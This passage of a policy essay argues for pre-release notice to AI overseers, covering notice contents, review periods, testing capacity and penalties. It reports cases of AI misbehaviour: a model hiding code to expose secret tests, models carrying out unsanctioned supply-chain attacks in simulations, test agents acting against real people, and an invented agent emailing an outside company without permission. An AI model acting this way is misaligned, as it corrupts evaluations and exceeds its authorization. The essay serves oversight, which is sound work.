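- The model's identity and lineage, meaning its exact version, the older model it grew out of and what has changed. An overseer that has already examined the older model can concentrate on the differences.
- The planned release: who will get the model, when and on what terms, and whether the developer will publish the weights.
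- Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, with the methods and conditions.
- The safeguards, and how often each one failed when testers attacked it.
- The security of the weights. A thief who copied them would have the model without the filters that the developer runs around it.
- Known incidents, including near misses during testing.
- Any unresolved disagreement among the developer's staff about whether the model is safe to release.
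- The name of a senior officer who certifies that the notice is accurate and complete.

Capability results are most informative when a notice sets them beside an older model's. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges. An overseer could not tell much from that number alone, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, and an increase that large is a good reason to look closer.

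Failure rates for safeguards matter because attackers can try more than once. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so the true odds are different. But an overseer who read only that Astra "robustly refuses" could not estimate them.

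Staff objections, like the internal documents in a merger filing, are useful because nobody wrote them for a regulator. But employees may stop writing their objections down once they know an overseer will read them. It would help to ask only for objections that were unresolved when the company decided to release, and to let the employees who raised them check the wording.

Requiring an officer to certify the notice would give that officer a personal reason to ask what is missing, as executives who sign a securities registration statement have. The notice would also set a baseline for later reports, as the investigator's brochure does in a drug trial. If the model did something dangerous that the notice had not described, the developer would have to report it.

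### What researchers have proposed

The broadest proposal is *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind. It would have developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would see details of training, including runs that had not started. All three groups would receive information about test results, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

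Their list includes training data and methods, which an overseer seldom needs to decide whether to ask for a delay. Biology is a partial exception. A developer may leave certain virology papers out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn their contents, and the overseer can't judge that safeguard without knowing what the developer left out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting a single test, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though much of it would also suit hacking tests. The developer would state which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how human experts did on the same questions and what result would have changed its conclusion. It would also state how long staff had to interpret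 the results before launch and whether they disagreed about them. The standard grades the reporting, not the test, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test in full.

Neither proposal includes much about models used inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) fill that gap in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* with questions about how the developer uses a model and who monitors it. These include whether the model works for minutes or for days without a person steering it, what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get it to fool the systems that monitor it. They also suggest new benchmark scores every 90 days, or at each major update if that comes sooner.

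| Proposal | What developers report | To whom | Sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training, uses, risks, incidents and safeguards | Governments, participating developers, independent experts | Training details go only to governments |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Methods and results of dangerous-capability tests | The public | An independent body sees them and publishes a statement |
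| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models | The public and regulators | Regulators and trusted outsiders get them in confidence |

Careful developers already write much of this down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has sections on training, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and possible misuse, along with a log of changes. Similar material goes into the EU's Model Report. For such developers, a notice would mostly mean sending the material earlier and adding what they now keep private.

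### A specimen notice

The notice below is invented, as are the developer (Tarn AI), its model and all the figures. A real notice would have the full test reports attached.

| Item | Tarn AI's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 4, build 212, made from Heron 3 with 4×10^25 further calculations |
| Planned release | 40 partner companies on July 15, 2027; the public, through an app, on August 2; no publication of weights |
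| Hacking tests | Build 212 with safeguards off took over a simulated company network in 0 of 10 attempts. Heron 3 also failed all 10. Testers stopped each attempt after eight hours. |
| Biology tests | Build 212 with safeguards off answered 44% of 300 expert virology questions correctly. Heron 3 scored 41% and human specialists 30%. |
| Safeguards | Of 2,000 attempts to trick the model into helping with an attack, 60 got past its own refusals. Eight of those also got past the outer filter. |
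| Weights | 14 employees can copy them, each with a colleague's approval. An outside security test in May found one flaw, which Tarn has fixed. |
| Incidents | On May 20 an agent running on Heron 4 emailed an outside company without permission. Staff noticed two days later. |
| Disagreement | One of five safety reviewers wanted a month of partner use before public release. |
| Certified by | Ines Kolar, chief technology officer, June 21, 2027 |

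If Tarn left out the sentence about the eight-hour limit, the overseer would read that Heron 4 failed every hacking test, as Heron 3 had. It would then probably spend its testers' time on biology and let the July release go ahead.

With that sentence included, the ten failures show only that Heron 4 can't take over the network in eight hours, and a criminal could let it run for a week. The overseer would want to repeat the test with a much longer limit, and might ask Tarn to hold back partner access until the runs finished. The officer's certificate should cover completeness as well as accuracy, because an officer certifying only that the figures were accurate could honestly sign the version without that sentence.

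### What documents can miss

A notice describes the tests that the developer thought of running. Someone else may think of a different one.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological dangers, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, 22 days before its release. One of its tests asks a model to help get a dangerous order past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also runs separate filters that block them. SecureBio switched the filters off to see what the model would do by itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

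SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off. With the filters on, every version had refused every request. A notice that gave only the result for the complete product would have shown a perfect score, and the overseer would not have known that nearly all the protection came from the filters. Attackers sometimes get past filters, and developers sometimes turn them off for trusted customers.

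Outside tests can also complicate a developer's general claims. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. On September 28, 25 days after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own simulations, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be right, because they come from different simulations and a model may improve in most situations while getting worse in one. An overseer with only the company's documents would have known about the improvement but not about AISI's finding.

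Developers can also mislead on purpose. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. A regulator is more likely to catch such deception by testing the product than by reading the manufacturer's results.

### The UK test of the Astra models

In December 2026 AISI published a test that in effect checks OpenAI's own risk ratings. OpenAI rates a model "critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

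AISI tested something close to the latter. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no network login. Their task was to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's scrambled password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave them only this objective.

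| Model | OpenAI's rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results match OpenAI's ratings for all three models, including the lower one for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that they support the critical rating OpenAI had already given both Astra models, so the test did not change OpenAI's judgment. The same test would be more useful to an overseer if a developer had rated a strong model too low, since a low rating saves a company trouble.

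The times in the table are also relevant to the Heron example, because an eight-hour limit would have turned at least half of each Astra model's successes into failures.

Test results should be reported with the conditions of the test, whether they come from a developer or an overseer. AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' hacking safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic security software, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

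Such a test is cheap to run once it exists. At the median cost, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have used about $2,000 of computing. But Zero Energy took five months to build (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and AISI had only four days, November 10 to 13, with a pre-release version of the model, which OpenAI launched on November 17. An overseer that waits for a notice before designing its tests will be much too late. It will also have to keep replacing them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

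Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made, including live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. AISI resumed most testing around October 1, so the pause was still in effect when GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3. An overseer that relies on hands-on testing needs secure facilities, and the documents to fall back on when those facilities are closed.

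### Objections to full disclosure

Developers have commercial reasons to say little. A competitor that learned of a new model's lineage and launch date could adjust its own plans, and one that learned how the model was trained could copy it. Kolt and colleagues also warn that reporting problems can damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and that a duty to hand over test results may lead some developers to test less. They suggest legally protecting what companies report in good faith. Pre-release access also helps, because developers gain less by skipping tests that the overseer will run anyway.

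Some details are dangerous in themselves. A list of the prompts that got past Heron 4's filter would help the overseer repair the filter, but it would also help a criminal get past it. A description of how the company guards its weights would also help both.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a lenient test for rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they offer. Courts are stricter when a rule demands opinions. California passed a law requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the state those assessments on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the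 First Amendment, even though the assessments would have gone to the government and not the public.

Keeping a notice confidential may therefore not be enough to protect it from a challenge. It is safer to request facts about the product, such as how many of the ten attempts succeeded and when the company stopped them, than views on a disputed subject, such as how great a danger the model poses to society. Most of the eight items are factual. Staff disagreement is the hardest to defend, and a requirement to submit objections that employees had already written would probably be easier to defend than a requirement that the company compose an account of them.

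### A notice in two parts

Most of these objections are weaker if the notice has a public part and a confidential one. Charnock and colleagues favor this for internal models, with summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted outsiders.

For Heron 4, the public part of the notice could name the model and its predecessor, summarize the test results and failure rates, describe the May 20 incident and name the certifying officer. It should also state the eight-hour limit, because readers need it to understand the result and it would not help an attacker. Only the overseer would get the prompts that beat the filter, details of how the weights are guarded, the partners' names and the reviewer's objection. Tarn could publish the public part on release day so that competitors would not learn the launch date from it in advance.

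The law should state in advance which items will become public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company could claim compensation if the government disclosed trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The company had no such claim for data submitted when the law already allowed disclosure.

Readers of the public part would still have to trust that it matched the confidential part. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body such as AISI see the sensitive details and add a statement to the published report. This review would have caught a public summary of Heron 4 that left out the time limit, provided the confidential part included it.

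This relies heavily on the body doing the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes President Trump's June order because the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centers as assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. An extra assessor would take more time, which the federation considers manageable, and would give more people access to the confidential part of the notice. Kolt and colleagues would limit that risk by sending each agency only what it needs. A biosecurity agency, for instance,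 would see the virology results but not the hacking ones.

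## How far in advance should notice be given?

Thirty days before public release is a reasonable default for a full notice, if the overseer has known about the model for months and has tests ready. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has recently had about two weeks to test some new models and calls the results preliminary. A 90-day wait for every release would allow more thorough testing but triple the number of models under review at once. Longer waits make more sense for a few hard cases and for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

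The table separates the time an overseer gets before an act from the reports it gets afterward.

| Rule | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| US merger | 30 days; a second request can add months | Usually nothing |
| EU merger | 25 working days, plus 90 for an in-depth review | Usually nothing |
| First human trial of a drug, US | 30 days | Serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
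| Drug trial registration, US law | Nothing | Entry within 21 days of the first enrollment; results usually a year after the last main measurement |
| First public share sale, US | 20 days on paper; 170 for Anthropic | Major events within four business days |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Threshold notice, often months ahead; Model Report by release day | Full report up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office accepts a delay |
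| California | Report by release day | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Report by release day | Incidents within 72 hours |
| China | Clearance before a public launch in practice, with no set period | Algorithm filing within ten working days |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days before partners get access, voluntary | Nothing |
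| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Report by release day | Incidents within 72 hours |

Merger and drug officials use their 30 days mainly to decide which cases need longer. A second request or a clinical hold can keep a case open for months. Most of the firm deadlines in the AI rules fall on release day or later. The executive order sets a maximum of 30 days, cut from 90 in a draft, and developers may ignore it. The older rules don't prove that 30 days is right for AI, because an AI overseer has to run tests as well as read a file, as an FDA reviewer does.

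### How long testers have had

Public figures on CAISI's testing times are scarce, so the best evidence comes from METR, SecureBio and AISI.

| Model | Tester | Access | What the tester did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From four weeks before release | Measured how long a task it could complete; did not assess alignment or misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Ran a few tests to supplement information from Anthropic |
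| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Ran five tasks; did not assess alignment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | From 22 days before release | Found a weak safeguard, which OpenAI then fixed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Four days | Completed 12 runs of a hacking test it had already built |

In both September reviews, METR assessed one danger, that the model might greatly speed up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Two weeks was enough to reach a preliminary answer about that one danger with the developer's help. An overseer that also had to check for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control would need more time or several teams working at once.

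METR's broader assessments take longer. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two earlier exercises, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October.

More time alone would not have solved every problem. In its June review of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. To find that limit by testing alone, METR would have had to write more hard tasks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

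METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests. The model hid code in its submissions to expose a task's secret tests, and in another case it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another month of the same test would have led to the same dispute over scoring.

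AISI could do so much in four days only because its test network was ready. The brief early notice, based on planned computing power, can give an overseer months to prepare without delaying anyone.

Testing can also start before the model is final. METR examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote up its findings on September 23, which was 47 days before Anthropic released the model. Someone has to check that such findings still hold for the version that customers get.

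For a time in 2026, AISI could not count on any lead time. The US government had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### How many models would be under review?

A longer review period also means more reviews open at the same time. R&D World cites an unnamed tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023.

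Launch dates since June suggest that the gap between releases depends on which models are counted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at intervals of 69 and 75 days. Going by the dates of METR's reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days, but Opus 5.5 arrived during the second interval and split it into gaps of 21 and 48 days. A gap of 49 days is therefore plausible if a law covers every strong model, while 75 days is closer if it covers only each company's strongest.

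Suppose that five developers each release a model every 49 days, for a total of about 37 releases a year, and that every review lasts the full period. The average number of models under review is the number of developers times the length of a review, divided by the gap between releases. For a 30-day review, that is 5 × 30 ÷ 49, or about 3.

| Length of review | Models under review, 49-day gap | Models under review, 75-day gap |
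|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 90 days | 9.2 | 6.0 |

These figures are averages, and several developers may file in the same week. They are also based on the median gap between releases rather than the mean, which would be longer if labs sometimes went many months without a release.

Under a 90-day rule, reviews of one developer's models would overlap. If the developer filed notice for one model on day 1 and another on day 50, it could not release the first until day 91, so the overseer would be examining both for 41 days. The developer might then drop the first model and wait for the second, better one, which would waste much of the first review.

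A longer deadline doesn't in itself require more staff. If each review took 40 person-weeks, 37 reviews would keep about 32 people busy all year, whether the deadline was 30 days or 90. With a 30-day deadline, though, each review would need about nine people working at the same time, and a rush of filings would be harder to handle.

CAISI may not be far from this capacity. SecureWorld counted about 40 assessments by May 2026. If nearly all of them came after the first agreements with developers in August 2024, the center was completing about 23 a year, and 37 a year would be roughly 60% more. Some of the 40 may have been much smaller than a full review before release.

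A reviewer's capacity matters most when a developer can release its model without approval once a deadline passes. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation with a deadline, after which the developer could release its model even if CAISI hadn't finished. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. Khan also suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

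### Designing the clock

A law could set different notice periods depending on who gets access to a model. It could, for example, require 14 days' notice before partners get access and 30 days' notice before the public does. A shorter period suits partners because the developer can cut off their access.

For example, Tarn AI, the developer of the invented model Heron 4, certified its notice on June 21, 2027, and plans to give partners access on July 15 and the public access on August 2. In the first week, the overseer reads that Tarn stopped every hacking test after eight hours, and asks for runs lasting several days. The overseer stops the clock on June 28 and restarts it when Tarn delivers the results on July 8. The 14-day period then ends on July 15 and the 30-day period on July 31, so Tarn can keep both release dates, though it would miss both if it took a month to deliver the results.

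The power to stop the clock needs limits, because an understaffed overseer could use it to give itself more time, as some people in the drug industry suspect the FDA of doing with its holds. The law could let the overseer stop the clock only for items that the notice should have included, and only in the first ten days.

To continue past 30 days, the overseer would have to extend the review formally and give written reasons. Suppose it cleared half of all notices after 10 days, took the full 30 days for another 40% and extended the last 10% to 90 days. The average review would last 26 days, and with a 49-day gap between releases, fewer than three models would be under review at a time. The hard cases would still get 90 days, but the caseload would be less than a third of what a flat 90-day rule would produce. Ten percent is close to the share of new drug applications that the FDA's drug center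 put on hold in 2013.

This only works if the overseer clears the easy cases early. American merger officials could also clear easy cases early, but they almost stopped doing so from 2022 to 2024.

Developers could also submit a notice in parts. They know the model's lineage and planned safeguards well before the last tests finish, so the overseer could read those sections first. It would then spend the final weeks reviewing test results and repeating the most important tests on the version due for release.

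A fix made during the notice period should extend it by only the few days needed to retest whatever the fix might have affected. If any change restarted a 30-day clock, a developer that learned of a flaw on day 25 would be tempted to release the model first and repair it later. Late changes do happen, as when SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks before launch.

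Publishing a model's weights justifies the longest notice period, because no one can recall them. The rules could let the developer offer the model on its own servers after 30 days but not publish the weights until day 90. Most users would lose little, and the overseer would see two months of real use while the developer could still switch the model off. The delay would mainly affect researchers who need the weights themselves.

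They would also have alternatives from abroad. R&D World notes that Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek all released open models within about three weeks in April 2026. It makes sense to reserve the 90 days for weights that might be more dangerous than any already available to download.

Developers can plan around notice periods only if they know what they are. The US government has declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

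### What delay costs

Delaying a release most clearly harms people who use new models to repair software. In the first month of Anthropic's restricted Mythos program, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. About 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, R&D World reports. If they had received the model 30 days later, they would have started those repairs a month later.

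However, not all of that month would have been lost. Epoch AI relays a claim that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but cautions that older models might have found many of the same flaws. The program came with up to $100 million in free usage, so the jump in discoveries may partly reflect how much searching the partners did.

The other common objection is foreign competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 30-day wait would use up 8% to 16% of that lead, and a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half.

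These figures overstate how much a wait before release would slow AI development. The developer can train its next model and use the current one internally during the wait, so if every release were delayed by 30 days, the fifth would be 30 days late, not 150. American customers would get each model a month later, but the developer's own progress need not slow much.

The dangers that a rushed review would miss are much harder to quantify. Some turn up quickly. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic found that people could get past a model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both problems. SecureBio reported the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra four days after it got access. Yet Fable 5 went on sale after thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards, and the government learned of a way around them within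 three days. These cases suggest that the first days of testing are the most useful, and that testing will not catch everything, however long the waiting period.

In an invented example, a 30-day wait costs developers and users $50 million per release. At 37 releases a year, the total is about $1.9 billion, and the waits break even if they prevent one $10 billion disaster about every five years. If the overseer makes only the four most worrying models wait each year, the total falls to $200 million, and the waits break even if they prevent one such disaster every 50 years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a review would prevent a disaster, which is a reason to require the longest waits for the models that look most dangerous.

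### Anthropic's voluntary delays

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two delays. It put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

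Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considered the delay less significant. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is still small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

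The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place while AI increasingly sped up its own development. Lifland predicts that the wait would delay AI as good as the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause but wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than Anthropic's and which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the research milestone by about 2 months and the white-collar one by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

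In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

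Critics who want AI development to stop find all this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days.

An overseer needs the waiting period mainly to check a model before it helps build the next one. Fourteen days usually include 10 business days, which is how long METR had with Opus 5.5. An outside tester with access from the first day could therefore reach a preliminary view in time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave time to fix a problem and test the model again.

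Voluntary delays are hard to verify from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a similar concern about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to build serious safeguards. If developers had to file a dated notice when they finished training a model, and keep records of its use, an overseer could at least check whether they had observed a 14-day wait.

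## What powers and penalties make notice effective?

If a notice reveals a serious danger, the overseer needs legal power to delay the release, and developers need a reason not to skip the notice. American AI laws provide little of either. None of the three state laws lets officials hold a model before release, and California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year. A short hold for missing information, like the FDA's, would be easier to justify than a full approval system, because some of the worst dangers have no agreed tests. Any power to stop releases needs limits, because officials could abuse it.

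### What the overseer has to show

An overseer's power depends on the question it has to answer and on who loses when the evidence is unclear.

American merger law bans deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The government has to prove this to a judge, but market shares can make that easier. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a merger is presumptively unlawful if it gives one company too large a share of a market and makes that market much more concentrated. It considered 30% clearly too large. If two banks with 20% and 15% of a local market planned to merge, the government could rely on those figures, and the banks would have to explain why competition would survive.

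The FDA assesses whether a trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, and it resolves doubt against the sponsor, whereas the SEC checks only whether a company has disclosed enough.

| Rule | What the overseer asks | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US merger law | May the deal substantially lessen competition? | The deal goes ahead |
| First human trial of a drug | Would participants face an unreasonable and significant risk? | The FDA can hold the trial |
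| Public share sale | Has the company told investors what they need to know? | SEC staff ask more questions, and the sale usually waits |
| California's SB 53 | Did the developer publish its documents, tell the truth and follow its own framework? | The model stays on sale |
| EU AI Act | Has the developer assessed and reduced the systemic risks? | The Commission can investigate while the model stays on sale |
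| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Does the model pose an imminent catastrophic risk? | The model stays on sale |

California's test is closest to the SEC's. A developer that honestly reported a dangerous model and followed a weak framework would comply. The FRONTIER Act's test does cover danger, but its "imminent" standard is hard to meet before anyone has used the model. An overseer might be very worried by a 5% chance that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus and still be unable to call the risk imminent.

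Senators are considering a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In September the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The scope of the blocking power would depend largely on how they defined "unsafe". Khan criticizes a similar gap in OpenAI's June proposal, which never defines "severe risk" even though several of its duties depend on the term.

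### Should AI models need approval?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that future models should be released after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed a month later ruled out mandatory licensing. But an essay in Just Security notes that the order also creates a government test of when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, and that a mandatory system would need such a test.

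*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed plan for such a system, borrowing from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run, and would have to describe the model, its expected capabilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the developer would propose an experiment for each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its use.

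The plan argues that this suits AI because only a few developers can afford to train the most dangerous models, and because they know far more about those models than the government does. Under an approval system, a developer that withheld evidence couldn't sell its model. The first reason may weaken over time, because the computing power needed for any given level of capability keeps falling and more developers will be able to afford it.

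Aircraft regulators have settled tests. A wing, for example, generally has to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, which engineers can check by loading a test wing. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI has no such list of requirements, and that researchers would still need to develop reliable experiments for each one. It also warns that developers might evade the system by using unapproved models internally.

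Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the problem in *An FDA for AI?*. Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as licensing that depends on the results of required experiments, and they see several ways in which AI fits it poorly:

- The product is hard to define. A pill in a pharmacy contains the same drug as the pill in the trial, but a model may get new tools a week after its tests.
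- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. A drug trial can show that one patient in 50 gets a rash, but no comparable data exist on how often an AI system will escape human control.
- The harm can spread to people who never use the product.
- Several companies may share responsibility, since one can train a model, another adapt it and a third put it to use.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They think regulators could learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

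The history of drug regulation suggests that regulators needn't wait until all the tests are ready. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had checked only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The law that Congress passed the next year let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. American drug approval began, then, as a notice duty with tacit clearance. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

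Even the 1938 law could stop a dangerous drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. This kept the drug, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a simple toxicity test would have shown that the 1937 medicine was dangerous, whereas thousands of hours of testing did not reveal the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

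Critics also object to the delay. The Cato Institute (2026) calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" and a poor way to govern fast-moving AI. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that mirrored what companies already did passed.

The leading developers disagree about how much power an overseer should have. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed FAA-style tests, with a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. OpenAI proposed compulsory tests but no power to block releases. Khan compares OpenAI's proposal to a well-funded government hacking team with a disclosure rule. Under this proposal, a developer could still be liable for a catastrophe, but a lawsuit would come too late to prevent it.

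A hold for missing information avoids part of this dispute, because the overseer doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. It only has to show that the developer left out a required test or ran one too badly to support its conclusion. For hacking, tests such as AISI's simulated network might also justify blocking a release because the model is unsafe. Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measure, so a hold on that ground should depend on missing evidence or on something the model has done.

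### When does a fine deter?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $1 million, so it would not deter such a company from breaking the rule to gain $2 million.

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals 10.5 minutes of that revenue, and one day of the merger penalty, $53,088, equals about 33 seconds. A fine of 3% of revenue, the usual maximum for a large company under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

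These figures show how small some fines are compared with revenue. But the developer's gain from breaking the rule is only the extra money it makes by releasing a model early, since it would have earned most of that revenue anyway.

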